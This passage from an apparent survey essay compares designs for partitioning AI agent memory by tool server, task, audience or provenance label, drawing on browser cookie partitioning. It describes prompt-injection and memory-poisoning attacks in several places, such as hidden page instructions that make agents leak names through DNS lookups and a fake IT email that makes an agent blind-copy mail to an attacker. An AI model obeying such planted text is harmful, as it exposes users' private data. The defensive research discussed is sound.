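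Trackers have no incentive to opt in, and even services with no interest in tracking must find time to change their code. Rasaii and colleagues point to Content Security Policy, a setting that protects a website against malicious scripts. Fewer than 2% of sites use it correctly, even though the site itself benefits. An agent host that left partitioning to the companies running tool servers could expect similarly low adoption.

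Firefox gives third parties no such choice. Grib and colleagues repeated the crawl with it and counted the sites on which a third party set each kind of cookie, this time including short-lived ones:

| Sites on which a third party set | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| a partitioned cookie | about 40% | about 70% |
| an unpartitioned cookie | about 70% | about 2.5% |

The 2.5% seems to be mostly a counting error, caused by pairs such as zoom.com and zoom.us that belong to one service. Third parties set cookies on about as many sites in Firefox as in Chrome, but Firefox partitioned them without needing any tracker's agreement. This is much stronger evidence for partitioning by default than the growth of CHIPS is for opt-in partitioning. But it covers only where cookies are stored, and a tracker that loses its shared cookie in Firefox can still use links, fingerprints or the visited site's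 own storage.

The defaults also depended on exceptions from the beginning. Firefox already granted storage access automatically when it blocked only known trackers, and Mozilla revised the Storage Access API before it turned partitioning on for everyone. Chrome likewise had FedCM by November 2022, CHIPS by May 2023 and Related Website Sets by that July, before it restricted third-party cookies for 1% of its users.

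## The case for one partition per tool server or data source

The proposal closest to browser partitioning is to file each memory under the tool server or data source it came from, and load it only when the agent uses that source again. The agent would then have the coeliac diagnosis in context when the user asks about the clinic, but not when it orders food or writes to the employer.

The host can apply this rule without understanding the memory, which is the rule's main attraction. It can identify which server returned a piece of text because it made the call. It doesn't have to determine whether a diagnosis is sensitive or whether a product description contains a hidden instruction. Firefox's double-keying had the same strength because it needed no list of trackers. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest,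 based on their reading of the literature rather than an experiment, that partitioned memory and separated privileges may prove more durable in multi-agent systems than filters that look for malicious prompts.

### Matching the browser's parts to the agent's

The tool server corresponds to the embedded third party, since both are outside services that supply content while the user is doing something else. The user's task corresponds to the top-level site, since it is what the user chose to do. A faithful copy of the browser's scheme would therefore file each memory under both:

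| Browser | Agent |
|---|---|
| the browser | the agent host |
| a cookie | a stored memory |
| third party (tracker.com) | tool server (the clinic's) |
| top-level site (foo.com) | task (explaining a letter) |
| `www.tracker.com^http://foo.com` | `clinic^explain-letter` |

With this double key, the agent could not read the diagnosis even when the user returned to the clinic for another task, such as booking the follow-up appointment. The alternative considered here is to file the memory under `clinic` alone, without the task.

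That is how browsers filed cookies before they partitioned them, so it may look like a step backwards. But the danger is different. A tracker only ever read its own cookies, and the harm came from reading the same one on many sites, so the protection had to come from the second label. In an agent, the harm comes from one server's material reaching another server, and a label for the source is enough to separate the two. An agent that searches its whole memory for anything resembling the request doesn't have even that label. (Whether the task should be a label as well, or instead, is a separate argument.)

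Cookies are a poor match for agent memory in other respects. Tracker.com wrote its own cookie, and the browser returned it unchanged. An agent's model writes the memory in its own words and the host keeps it, so the clinic may never learn that the note exists. A note can also have several sources. "Has coeliac disease, prefers Friday deliveries" combines information from the clinic and the shop, so the host must either split it or find a rule for notes with two owners.

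Logins are another difference between browsers and agents. Browser partitioning hampered trackers because the cookie was often all that connected a user's visits to different sites. A shop's tool server usually has the user's account, so it can connect every order whatever the host does with its memory. Partitioning that memory can only limit what the shop learns from other sources.

The closest thing to a cookie in MCP is a "handle" rather than memory. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), a finalised change to the protocol, removed MCP's sessions because hosts disagreed about what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open until the user closed the program. A shop's server can instead return a handle for a basket, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls. Like a cookie, a handle is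 a string that lets the server find its own records. But a browser sends a cookie only to the site it belongs to, and a handle is ordinary text in the conversation that the model could send to any server. Alexander therefore recommends that servers check the user's login on every call. Servers without logins should make their handles long, random and short-lived.

Alexander counts it as an advantage that "the model decides what is shared and what is isolated." For example, several copies of an agent researching products in parallel need separate browser windows but a common basket, and the model can use handles to arrange both. An enforced partition takes that decision away from the model.

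### What MCP keeps apart

MCP already has a principle of isolation between servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation, nor 'see into' other servers". However, the page has no rule about persistent memory.

A host could therefore follow the principle exactly and still keep one memory for everything. The shop's server would be unable to query the clinic's server, but the model could read the clinic's diagnosis from memory and include it in an order.

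A consent rule in the specification comes closer to covering this. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before they expose user data to a server, and forbids them to send resource data (documents and other data that a server offers for reading) elsewhere without it. The rule seems to cover the clinic's letter. It is less clear how it applies to a one-line note that the model wrote after reading the letter, especially if the host no longer records where the note came from.

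Others have started to propose rules for memory outside MCP. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) distinguishes the temporary context of one request from memory that a system must govern for longer. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which has no official standing as a standard.

### Restricting where a session can send data

A stricter rule comes from research on agentic browsers, whose built-in agents can open pages and use the user's logged-in accounts. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes attacks on several of these products. In one attack, the user asks the agent to summarise a page that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, opens another site where the user is logged in, finds a name there, and tries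 to open an address like `name.wikipedia.org`. The address doesn't exist, but the browser has to look it up, so anyone who can watch its unencrypted DNS traffic learns the name. Cookie partitioning doesn't prevent this, because the agent visits the second site just as the user would.

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy, the long-standing browser rule that restricts how a script from one origin can access data from another. An origin is a scheme, host name and port, so it is narrower than a site. The agent's software would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat, and the list would determine where the agent can send requests:

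- With no origin on the list, it can send them anywhere.
- With one origin, it can send them only to that origin.
- With two or more, it can't send any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced what the model wrote.

If $O$ is the set of origins on the list, one condition covers all three cases. The agent may send a request to origin $r$ only if

$$O \subseteq \{r\}.$$

Each attached file counts as a separate origin. A web search counts as several, so the agent can search only while the list is empty. In the attack above, the malicious page would be the first entry on the list. The agent could then not open the user's account on the other site or the made-up Wikipedia address.

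This rule governs a single chat session. A new session starts with an empty list, so a host that loaded an old memory without its origins would give the agent a diagnosis and permission to send it anywhere. To prevent this, the host could store each memory $m$ with the list as it stood when the model wrote it, $O_m$, and add those origins to the new session's list whenever it loads the memory. For the three-server assistant, that would work as follows:

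| Memory | Origins stored with it | Whom the agent can contact after loading it |
|---|---|---|
| "Prefers morning appointments", typed by the user at the start of a chat | none | anyone |
| The diagnosis, from the clinic's letter | clinic | the clinic |
| A meal plan, written after reading the letter and the shop's catalogue | clinic, shop | nobody |

The agent could still use the meal plan to answer the user's questions, but it couldn't order the ingredients. It also couldn't search for gluten-free restaurants once it had loaded the diagnosis.

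A host that searched its whole memory for every request would soon load entries from two origins, which would leave the agent unable to contact any server. The host would do better to choose the destination first and load only memories that satisfy $O_m \subseteq \{r\}$. For example, before contacting the shop, it would load notes that came only from the shop and notes with no outside origin. Applied to stored memory, Trail of Bits' rule therefore leads to one partition for each server, plus a common one for what the user typed before any outside content arrived.

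Trail of Bits describes the rule as a long-term solution that needs more research and does not report any test of how many ordinary tasks it would block.

### A separate memory for each app

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, built and measured a less strict design. A central component, the hub, receives the user's requests. Each outside app runs in its own "spoke", a separate process with its own instance of the language model and its own persistent memory. A food order would go through these steps:

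1. A language model in the hub reads the request and chooses the shop's app.
2. The hub searches its memory for information the app may need and asks the user for permission to share it.
3. The shop's spoke receives the request and whatever the user has approved, and adds what it remembers from earlier orders.
4. If the spoke needs help from another app, it asks the hub, which relays messages in a fixed format and asks for the user's consent.

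Ordinary programs, not language models, pass messages between the hub and spokes, so a planted instruction can't make them break the rules. Each app can send network requests only to its own registrable domain, the same unit Firefox uses in its partition key.

IsolateGPT's hub, however, keeps a record of the user's interactions with every app. The system is like a browser with partitioned cookies and a Storage Access prompt, except that the hub holds the shared store, which covers every app.

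One of the IsolateGPT case studies closely resembles the coeliac example. A user books a doctor's appointment, mentioning recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma, and then asks for a flight to Paris. In a comparison system without isolation, the model sent the medical history to the travel app in a field for other information. IsolateGPT proposed to share the same data, but the user's refusal stopped it. The refusal also withheld the user's name and email address, so the travel app had to ask for them.

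How well isolation stops attacks also depends on the user. Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or to steal data from it or from the system. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission prompt, which always carried a warning. The researchers assumed that users would always heed the warning, so that no attack would succeed, but they did not test this assumption.

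The researchers report no loss of functionality. On all three sets of tasks that used apps, the two systems had the same scores for correct final answers (100%, 100% and 95%). In one set, the agent has to type a given string using 26 apps, one for each letter of the alphabet. The benchmark shows that an agent can coordinate isolated apps, but it provides little evidence about personal memory, because none of its tasks requires the agent to recall in one app something the user once told another.

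Isolation also took time, mostly because the hub and every spoke had to make their own plans and search their own memories:

| Type of request | Requests | Average time without isolation | Average time with isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps, no exchange of data | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
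| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. But 62 of the 103 requests used one app or none, and the average time roughly doubled when a task needed several apps. The system granted all permissions automatically in these tests, so the figures leave out the time a person would spend reading prompts. However, they include the time taken to start every spoke from scratch, which a system in regular use could avoid. In a sample of the requests, isolation made the model calls 1.85 times as expensive. The tests used GPT-4 in 2024, so the ratios are more informative now than the absolute times.

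Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) later showed in *ACE* that a malicious app could use its description, which IsolateGPT trusts, to influence the hub's planning, and could use its output to disrupt a task. Separate memories don't prevent either attack, because the hub must still read something from each app to coordinate them. Li, Mallick and colleagues also expect frequent permission prompts to tire users.

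### Attacks that stay within one server

Partitioning by server does not stop an attack that begins and ends on the same server. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked an agent to summarise their Instagram page. The agent followed the instructions in the message and collected the names of the user's contacts. The same-origin rule would stop the agent from sending those names to the attacker's website, but not from sending them through Instagram's own chat, since that involves only one origin.

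The same can happen through stored memory. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an email disguised as a notice from an IT department, with a false rule that anyone sending mail from a command-line program must copy each message to a compliance address. The agent saved this as a procedure. In a later session, when the user asked it to send a colleague a status update, it sent a blind copy to the attacker. A partition labelled "mail" would have loaded the false procedure just as the agent was preparing to send the update.

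Ma and colleagues divide memory by how much authority each entry has, not by server. Their design has three zones, and splits the agent into four roles with different access:

| Zone | Contents | Roles that read it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the user's standing rules | planner, gatekeeper, executor | the user only |
| Trusted | confirmed facts and approved procedures | planner, gatekeeper, executor (the observer sees only the notes on tools) | gatekeeper |
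| Untrusted | claims from emails, web pages and other outside content, with their sources | observer, gatekeeper | observer |

The observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted zone, but can't send messages or take other outward actions. The gatekeeper compares each claim with the policy and trusted zones and decides whether to move it into the trusted zone. The planner divides up the user's request and the executor carries it out, and neither can read the untrusted zone. The false mail procedure therefore stays in the untrusted zone, where the part of the agent that sends email can't read it. A second fake email "confirming" the first doesn't help the attacker, because its claims also go into the untrusted zone, which the gatekeeper doesn't use as evidence.

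Across four attack scenarios and four language models, attacks succeeded in 372 of 480 trials on the unprotected agent and in 6 of 480 on the agent protected by ZoneClaw. The protected agent completed the user's own task in 458 trials. The six attacks that succeeded against it were all on one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, in a scenario that directed the agent to a fake documentation site.

Most of the protection came from the gatekeeper's decisions about what could cross between zones, and separate zones alone were not enough. In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept the zones but automatically copied every claim into the trusted one. Attacks succeeded in 34 of 60 trials, compared with 50 of 60 on the unprotected agent and none with the full design.

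ZoneClaw made the agent take 2.26 times as long in the email scenario, mainly because the roles wait for one another, although the agent processed only 7% more tokens. On 30 office tasks with no attack, the agent averaged 47.0% with ZoneClaw and 50.6% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The prototype enforces its zones by controlling what each role loads and which tools it can use. Ma and colleagues did not test whether it would withstand an attack on the underlying operating system.

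These results are good evidence for restricting which memories can guide an action, but they don't support using the tool server as the partition key. ZoneClaw keeps confirmed facts from every source together in the trusted zone. A genuine diagnosis could pass the gatekeeper's check, and the executor would then have access to it while writing to the employer. A partition for each server keeps the diagnosis out of the letter but lets through the false mail procedure that ZoneClaw blocks. A host could use both, with a trusted and an untrusted zone inside each server's partition.

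Two of the four attack scenarios, one using email and the other a workplace chat, stay within a single service. In the other two, a claim planted on a forum or a marketplace sends the agent to the wrong source for a later task. A strict partition would probably have stopped those two attacks, because the agent would not have loaded its notes from the forum while consulting the official documentation. But the later task also required genuine facts from the forum, so the partition would have made the agent fail it.

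### The diagnosis, the food order and the letter

Suppose the three-server assistant keeps separate partitions for the clinic, the shop and mail. It explains the clinic's letter and saves the diagnosis in the clinic's partition. When the user later asks about the follow-up appointment, the host reopens that partition and the assistant can use everything in it.

The planted line in the shop's product description is now much less dangerous. The model may still save the claim that the customer wants copies of all correspondence, but the host files it under the shop. When the assistant writes to the employer a few days later, the host loads only the mail partition and the false preference stays out of the context. (If the assistant used the shop and the mail server in one session, the claim could still reach the email through the shared context.)

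The letter to the employer leaves out the diagnosis, as it should. But the assistant needs the appointment date to ask for the right morning off, and that date may also be in the clinic's partition. If it is, the user has to supply it, because the partition restricts everything from the clinic's server, whether it's a harmless date or a private diagnosis.

Under this design, the assistant can't fill the food order correctly from the request as the user phrased it. The user asks for a week's groceries, and the host opens the shop's partition, which doesn't mention gluten, so the assistant orders food the user can't eat. This is worse than a slower or less personal answer because the assistant has no sign that information is missing and so no reason to ask.

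This assumes that the letter arrived through the clinic's own server. If the clinic had emailed it, the diagnosis would be in the mail partition, and the host would load it for the letter to the employer. A mail server carries messages from doctors, banks, friends and strangers, so giving it a single partition separates very little. The host could partition by sender instead, but then a message the user's partner forwarded from the clinic would count as the partner's. Browsers avoided most of this trouble because every response comes from an identifiable domain, but a tool server running on the user's own computer may not have one.

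### Tasks that need several servers

One objection is that people use agents to combine services. An assistant that finds a flight, checks the calendar and emails a colleague uses three servers for one purpose. Trail of Bits' rule would prevent it from sending the email after it had read from the flight and calendar servers. The rule would also rule out Alexander's shopping example, in which agents read several websites and add what they find to one basket.

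Defenders of the partition can reply that some of these tasks only need to *read* from several servers. IsolateGPT handles a taxi fare comparison by querying each taxi app separately and combining the answers in a spoke that has no app of its own. In the researchers' test, one taxi app instructed the model to add $10 to its competitor's fare. The attack worked in the system without isolation but failed in IsolateGPT, because the instruction reached only the malicious app's own spoke. Once the user has chosen a taxi, the agent can make the booking in that company's spoke.

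Other tasks need a fact to move from one server to another, and the host can ask the user for permission to move only that fact. For the food order, the host could pass on "gluten-free products only" as a dietary setting, much as FedCM passes on only the details needed for a sign-in. "Gluten-free" still hints at the diagnosis, but it reveals less, and many people without the disease also buy gluten-free food. The shop's partition can then store the setting, so the user only has to approve it once.

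This works only if the user or some component recognizes that the fact is needed. IsolateGPT's hub can detect this because it stores everything, but that leaves one component that reads across all the partitions and could pass on too much or be deceived. Without such a component, the user has to remember to mention gluten and loses much of the benefit of an assistant with a memory.

Permission prompts have limits too. Firefox began granting some storage access automatically to avoid showing too many, and an agent that makes dozens of tool calls could easily produce more prompts than a browser. IsolateGPT lets users approve an exchange once, for a session or permanently, but irreversible actions such as purchases need approval every time. Permanent approvals reduce interruptions, but each one removes part of the partition.

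The case for one partition per server or data source is therefore strongest for servers such as a clinic's or a bank's, which hold sensitive information that other services rarely need. Closing these partitions, with occasional approved exceptions, would prevent serious leaks with modest drawbacks. The case is much weaker for mail and calendars, which contain material from everyone the user deals with, because an agent gets most of their value by connecting that material.

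## The case for one partition per task, project or audience

The second position is that a memory's origin matters less than why the user shared it and who was there at the time. The coeliac diagnosis is equally private, and equally relevant to a food order, whether it comes through the clinic's server or in an email. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, argues that memory should follow "its audience, not the channel that carries it". On this view, one partition can hold facts from several servers if they belong to the same task, project or group of people.

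The position draws on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms under which it is shared. Partitioning by server roughly tracks who sent the information, so it can't distinguish a diagnosis going to a dietitian from the same diagnosis going to an employer.

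### Choosing what one task needs

An early design of this kind keeps a single store and selects from it afresh for each task. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, split the assistant into two language models. If the user wants a table at a restaurant, the design works as follows:

1. The user states the task before the assistant contacts the restaurant.
2. The first model, the minimiser, reads the task and everything stored about the user, and picks out the items the task requires.
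3. The second model talks to the restaurant and has only those items in its context.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the user decides whether to share it.

The restaurant may try to trick the second model. In one of the researchers' attacks, it claims that invading aliens will attack unless the assistant reveals the user's age. Such a trick can extract only what the minimiser has already released, because the minimiser never reads the restaurant's messages. An ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld when the questions were straightforward, but only 45% under a one-message attack of this type. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack.

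The test used 20 invented users with 26 facts each, and every conversation was one question and one answer. The researchers also compared pairs of tasks by counting how many of the 26 facts had the same label, "share" or "withhold", in both. The labels matched for only 8 facts between a doctor's appointment and a request for film ideas, but for 25 between a job interview and a restaurant booking. The host can therefore infer a lot from the task about what to load, but it wouldn't need a separate partition for every task, since some need almost the same facts.

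AirGapAgent assumes the stored data is trustworthy. Poisoned memory violates that assumption, because the minimiser would read a planted "preference" along with everything else. The minimiser is also a language model, so its choices are not guaranteed.

### Projects in ChatGPT and Claude

Consumer products have mostly used a simpler boundary, a project that the user creates to hold related chats and files. OpenAI added an option called project-only memory to ChatGPT in August 2025. In his blog post *ChatGPT release notes*, the software developer Willison welcomed it as the memory feature he had most wanted, because it let him control which old conversations could influence a new one.

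OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two settings. With project-only memory, chats in the project can use one another but not saved memories or outside conversations, and chats elsewhere can't use the project's chats. Default memory varies by plan. On personal and Business plans, chats inside and outside the project can refer to each other, except for chats in another project that is set to project-only. On Enterprise and Edu plans, past chats stay within their project but saved memories are available everywhere.

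Users can now change a project's memory setting after creating the project. If they choose project-only, ChatGPT removes the project's information from the memory it uses elsewhere, which may take a few hours. But they have to do this for each project because there is no global switch. They also can't see a list of what a project remembers.

Project-only memory also excludes facts that the user wants available everywhere. In *Allow Project Isolation Without Disabling Saved Memory*, a request on OpenAI's forum, Mina_Blue asked for projects that are isolated by default but share one set of saved memories. The Enterprise and Edu default already comes close to this.

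Claude's default became looser during autumn 2026. At the end of August, Anthropic described each project as having its own memory space, separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. By late November, Anthropic said that a project still has its own memory and can't use another project's, but that its chats also use the user's account memory, and chats outside projects can use what the project has saved. To isolate a project completely, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on its page.

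Under the new default, information could still pass indirectly from one project to another. A chat outside any project could use a memory from the health project and save something based on it to account memory, which the work project can read.

Both companies also let users move chats into, out of and between projects, as Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* explains for Claude, so a user can refile a chat that started in the wrong place. Moving the chat may not correct everything the assistant has already saved, since Claude keeps memories even after the user deletes the chat they came from.

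### Scopes for developers

Mem0, a company that provides memory storage for agents, lets developers label entries with four identifiers: the user, the agent, the app and the run, which usually means one session. Every search must include at least one of them, according to Mem0's *Search Memories*. However, Mem0 filters only by the identifiers included, so a search by user alone covers that user's memories from every app and run.

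Mem0's tutorial *Partition Memories by Entity* shows how a memory search can return too much or too little. A traveller called Cam tells a travel-planning agent that he avoids shellfish and prefers boutique hotels. The developer later adds a chef agent that searches by user only, and it retrieves the hotel preference too. The tutorial fixes this leak by narrowing the search to the chef's own agent, app and run. The chef then asks for "any food alerts" and gets back only Cam's liking for Kyoto kaiseki, a style of Japanese dinner. The narrower search excludes the hotel preference, as intended, but also the shellfish warning, the one travel memory the chef needed.

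The agent identifier also may not show which agent a user was talking to. Mem0 normally attributes each fact to whoever stated it, so a fact from the user carries the user's identifier and no agent's. A developer who wants to separate what Cam told the chef from what he told the travel planner has to use the app or run identifier instead.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts more of the boundary outside the application's code. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends partitioning by session, user, tenant (a customer organisation), agent or group, whichever suits the work, and allowing access across partitions only when someone grants an exception. In AWS's AgentCore Memory service, a developer writes a path such as `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences`, and the service fills in the current user's identifier. A separate access policy limits which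 paths each agent can open, regardless of what the model requests.

AWS allows shared memory, such as a team's notes or a product manual, if the developer deliberately creates a shared path for it. Separate AWS guidance, *AGENTPERF03-BP01 Implement tiered memory management systems*, advises tying the memory's key to the identity the agent has logged in under, so that a forgotten filter can't expose another user's records.

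| Product | Default for one user's memory | Narrower option | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal and Business plans | shared between projects and other chats | project-only memory | ChatGPT, once the user selects it |
| ChatGPT, Enterprise and Edu plans | saved memories shared, past chats kept within each project | project-only memory | ChatGPT, once the user selects it |
| Claude | each project's memory combined with account memory, other projects excluded | "Use account memory" turned off | Claude, once the user selects it |
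| Mem0 | everything under the identifiers in the search | further identifiers in the search | Mem0, if the developer's code includes them every time |
| AgentCore Memory | whatever paths the developer defines | a path for each session or group | an access policy outside the model |

None of these products identifies a task automatically. Users create projects, and developers choose identifiers. The most firmly enforced boundaries, such as AWS's user paths, mainly separate one person from another and don't separate one person's health information from their work information.

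### Who was in the conversation

A host can determine audience more easily than purpose. Liu's design is for an assistant that talks privately with its owner and also joins conversations with other people on the owner's behalf. The assistant keeps one memory store but labels each memory with the people who were present when it was recorded.

Let $F$ be a memory and $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$ its audience, which always includes the owner. Let $V(C)$ be the set of people who can see the current turn of conversation $C$. The host may load $F$ only if

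$$V(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F).$$

The host loads a memory only if every current viewer belonged to the memory's original audience. It checks this before calling the model, using the messaging service's records to identify the viewers, not what anyone writes in the chat. If those records are missing or contradictory, it treats everyone as a possible viewer and loads only public memories.

Suppose the owner has two contacts, Alice and Bob. The owner has told the assistant privately about a job search. The owner and Alice have planned a surprise party for Bob. All three have agreed to have dinner on Saturday, and the owner's office address is public.

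| Who can see the current turn | Job search (owner) | Party (owner, Alice) | Dinner (owner, Alice, Bob) | Office address (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Owner and Alice | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Owner and Bob | no | no | yes | yes |
| All three | no | no | yes | yes |
| Unknown | no | no | no | yes |

Two useful properties follow from the rule. The first is **one-way confinement**. The host loads a memory only if everyone in $V(C)$ is also in $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$, so the memory never reaches a viewer the owner kept it from. The party plan stays out of the group chat because Bob is there.

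The second is **recall across channels**. Removing people from a conversation can't make the subset test fail, so if $V(C_1) \subseteq V(C_2)$, the host can load everything in $C_1$ that it could load in $C_2$. Bob can ask about Saturday's dinner in a private text message even though the three of them arranged it by email. If each chat had a separate memory, the host couldn't load the dinner plans in the text message. If memories were labeled only with Bob's name, the host couldn't distinguish what he learned in the group from what he said in confidence. Browser partitions don't have this one-way access, since Firefox opens a partition only if both parts of the key match exactly.

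The rule also limits memory poisoning. The people actually present determine a planted memory's audience, regardless of any audience named in its text, so an instruction from Bob can't enter a conversation between the owner and Alice. It can still enter a conversation between Bob and the owner, or one with the owner alone. Liu presents this as a confidentiality property and does not claim that the memory's content is sound.

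Liu tested an implementation on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to pry, planted memories and inconsistent records of who was present. No forbidden fact entered the context in any of them, and the system fell back to public memories in all 16 cases that called for it. The rule excludes forbidden facts by construction, so the absence of leaks shows that the code followed the rule in these cases, not that the rule withstood unpredictable attackers. The comparison is weak for a similar reason, because Liu defined the baseline as a system that loads everything relevant, including forbidden facts, instead of running a rival system.

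The system's summaries of people and places don't fit into a single audience's partition, because they may combine facts from several audiences without recording which audience each fact came from. The host can't check such a summary fact by fact, so it withholds the whole summary from everyone except the owner.

The rule can also block facts that everyone in a chat already knows. If the owner tells Alice about an engagement on Monday and Bob on Tuesday, the store holds one memory for each conversation, and the assistant can't use either in the group chat. The rule blocks even more when Carol joins the group. She wasn't in the audience for anything the other three said before, so the assistant can't use any of their shared history in that chat except for what is public.

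OpenAI automatically sets ChatGPT's shared projects to project-only memory, and they keep that setting even after the owner has removed every collaborator. This keeps each member's private memories out of a chat that others can read, much as Liu's rule would. But new members can see the project's existing chats and files, so the audience is the project's current members, rather than its members when a message was written.

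### Summaries and a larger test

A few weeks later, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extended the rule to memories that the assistant derives from other memories. The system can keep the derived facts separate by audience. If it has to combine them, the result goes only to people who were in the audience of every source, so a summary of the party and the dinner would go only to the owner and Alice. If it can't establish the sources, it doesn't use the result.

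The extension also lets the owner grant access to a particular memory. Once the surprise is over, the owner could grant the party plan to an audience of the owner and Bob. The assistant could then discuss it with Alice or with Bob, but still not with both together, because the system checks each permitted audience separately. To allow that, the owner would have to grant the plan to all three as a group. This is stricter than most people would expect, but it prevents two narrow permissions from combining into a broader one.

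Liu's second evaluation compared running systems on 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations. It measured whether forbidden memories entered the context and whether the systems found the memories that viewers were entitled to. Recall@5 is the share of the relevant evidence that appears among the first five results:

| How the system selects memories | Contexts containing a forbidden memory | Recall@5 |
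|---|---|---|
| By relevance, from the whole store | 82% | 0.674 |
| From a separate store for each session | none | 0.740 |
| By relevance, after the audience check | none of 200,000 | 0.972 |

The audience check improved recall because similar facts about other people no longer competed for the five places in the search results. On one type of question, recall was 0.974 with or without the check when no such facts were present. With eight of them in the store, recall fell to 0.616 without the check but stayed at 0.974 with it. Session stores did worse because they couldn't reach facts that the same people had shared in a different session.

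This is good evidence that an audience partition needn't make an assistant forgetful, but the generator deliberately added the competing facts. On three existing sets of memory questions, which weren't designed to test audiences, all the systems had about the same recall. Forbidden memories in the context also seldom led the model to answer with a fact about the wrong person. That happened in 7 of 9,984 answers, too few for Liu to confirm that the audience check reduced such errors.

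The rule works only if the host correctly identifies the viewers. If it links Alice's phone number to Bob by mistake, it will treat Alice as Bob when it applies the rule.

### Projects and audiences for the three-server assistant

Suppose the user keeps two closed projects in the three-server assistant. They read the clinic's letter and order groceries in one called Food and Health, and write to the employer in one called Work. The diagnosis is in the context for the food order, so the assistant chooses gluten-free bread and pasta, which it couldn't do with a partition for each server. The Work project has no access to the diagnosis, and the user only has to give it the appointment date. If the shop's product description plants a false preference about copying correspondence, that preference stays in Food and Health.

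This works because the user happened to group the tasks well. If groceries had their own project, the assistant would again order food the user can't eat. The letter would fit just as naturally in Food and Health, since it concerns a clinic appointment, but then the context would contain both the diagnosis and the planted preference. Nothing separates the servers inside a project, so the shop's text can affect an email, and only the model's behavior keeps the diagnosis out of the order form.

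The audience rule has a gap here as well. When the user asks for the letter, only the user is in the conversation, so the host can load every memory. The employer isn't a viewer of the chat but will read what comes out of it. Liu leaves the safety of the assistant's actions outside the design. To protect the letter, the host would have to count its recipient as a viewer:

$$V(C) = \{\text{user}, \text{employer}\}.$$

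The diagnosis, which the user has discussed only with the assistant, then stays out. If the host also treats the shop as a viewer, the diagnosis stays out of the food order too, and the agent orders the wrong pasta again. The user could grant the shop a derived memory, "gluten-free products only", much as they could under a per-server partition. AirGapAgent's minimiser might identify this restriction without the user's help, since dietary restrictions are clearly relevant to a food order, but a model would have to read the whole memory store.

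### Tasks have no address bar

The main difficulty with using tasks as keys is that nothing marks the start and end of a task as clearly as the address bar marks the top-level site. A user may discuss the clinic's letter, order dinner and return to the letter in one chat, then come back to the appointment the following week. *T-Mem* (2026), a design for long-term conversational memory, notes that a session can mix several events and that one event can span several sessions.

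Some memory systems use a language model to find the boundaries. *HyperMem* (2026) gives a model the conversation so far and has it decide whether the new messages begin a new episode. The model looks first for a real change of topic, then for a change of purpose, a gap of hours or days, and phrases that close one subject and open another. It can also defer the decision until there is more text. *Membox* (2026) notes that this is harder than dividing a finished transcript because an agent has to decide as each message arrives, without access to later ones.

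These systems draw boundaries to help the agent find memories, so a mistake usually means a worse answer. In a partition, the same mistake can show a diagnosis to the wrong reader. A boundary that depends on the conversation's wording can also be manipulated. If the messages include tool results, a hostile page could contain a convincing transition to another subject, which would influence which partition opens next. Cookies don't have this problem, because an embedded tracker can't change the top-level site by describing a different one.

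Some tasks fit more than one partition. *T-Mem* lets a stretch of conversation belong to several topics at once, and the request for time off would reasonably fall under both health and work. That helps retrieval, but a memory readable from both partitions lets information pass between them.

One option is to let users set the boundaries, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Injected text can't easily change a project that the user has selected. But users have to think about the boundary before they need it, and under the current defaults, anyone who never opens the settings gets little separation. CHIPS had a similar weakness because it was opt-in, although users have more reason to protect a medical diagnosis than trackers have to partition their cookies.

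The host could instead partition memory by something it can check, such as the account, the people in the conversation or the recipient of an email, though none of these is the same as a task. Audience is the most useful of them when the assistant writes to other people, because the list of recipients is definite and the host can fall back to public memories when it doesn't recognize an address. When the user is alone with the assistant, audience can't separate two purposes, so the host still depends on projects or a model's guess.

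When it's unclear whether to continue the old partition, the host could start a new one. A mistaken split usually makes the user repeat something, but a mistaken merger may disclose a fact, which can't be undone. The food order is an exception because the assistant wouldn't know to ask for the missing information.

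## The case for one store with provenance labels

Partitioning by server or by task fails whenever a fact belongs on both sides of the boundary, as the coeliac diagnosis does. Under the third position, the host keeps all of the user's memories in one store and labels each with its provenance. The label restricts what a memory can cause, but not where the model can read it. The assistant could read a claim from the shop's product page while writing to the employer, but it could not send a copy of the letter to an address from that page.

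ZoneClaw also restricted memories by authority, though it moved them between separate zones. With labels, the restriction stays attached to the memory wherever it goes.

### What a label contains

Hu and colleagues set out the fullest version of this design in ClawMMU. The name comes from the memory management unit, the part of a computer that attaches permissions to each block of memory and checks them on every access, without examining what the block contains. ClawMMU would treat agent memory in the same way, with a label of four fields on every entry:

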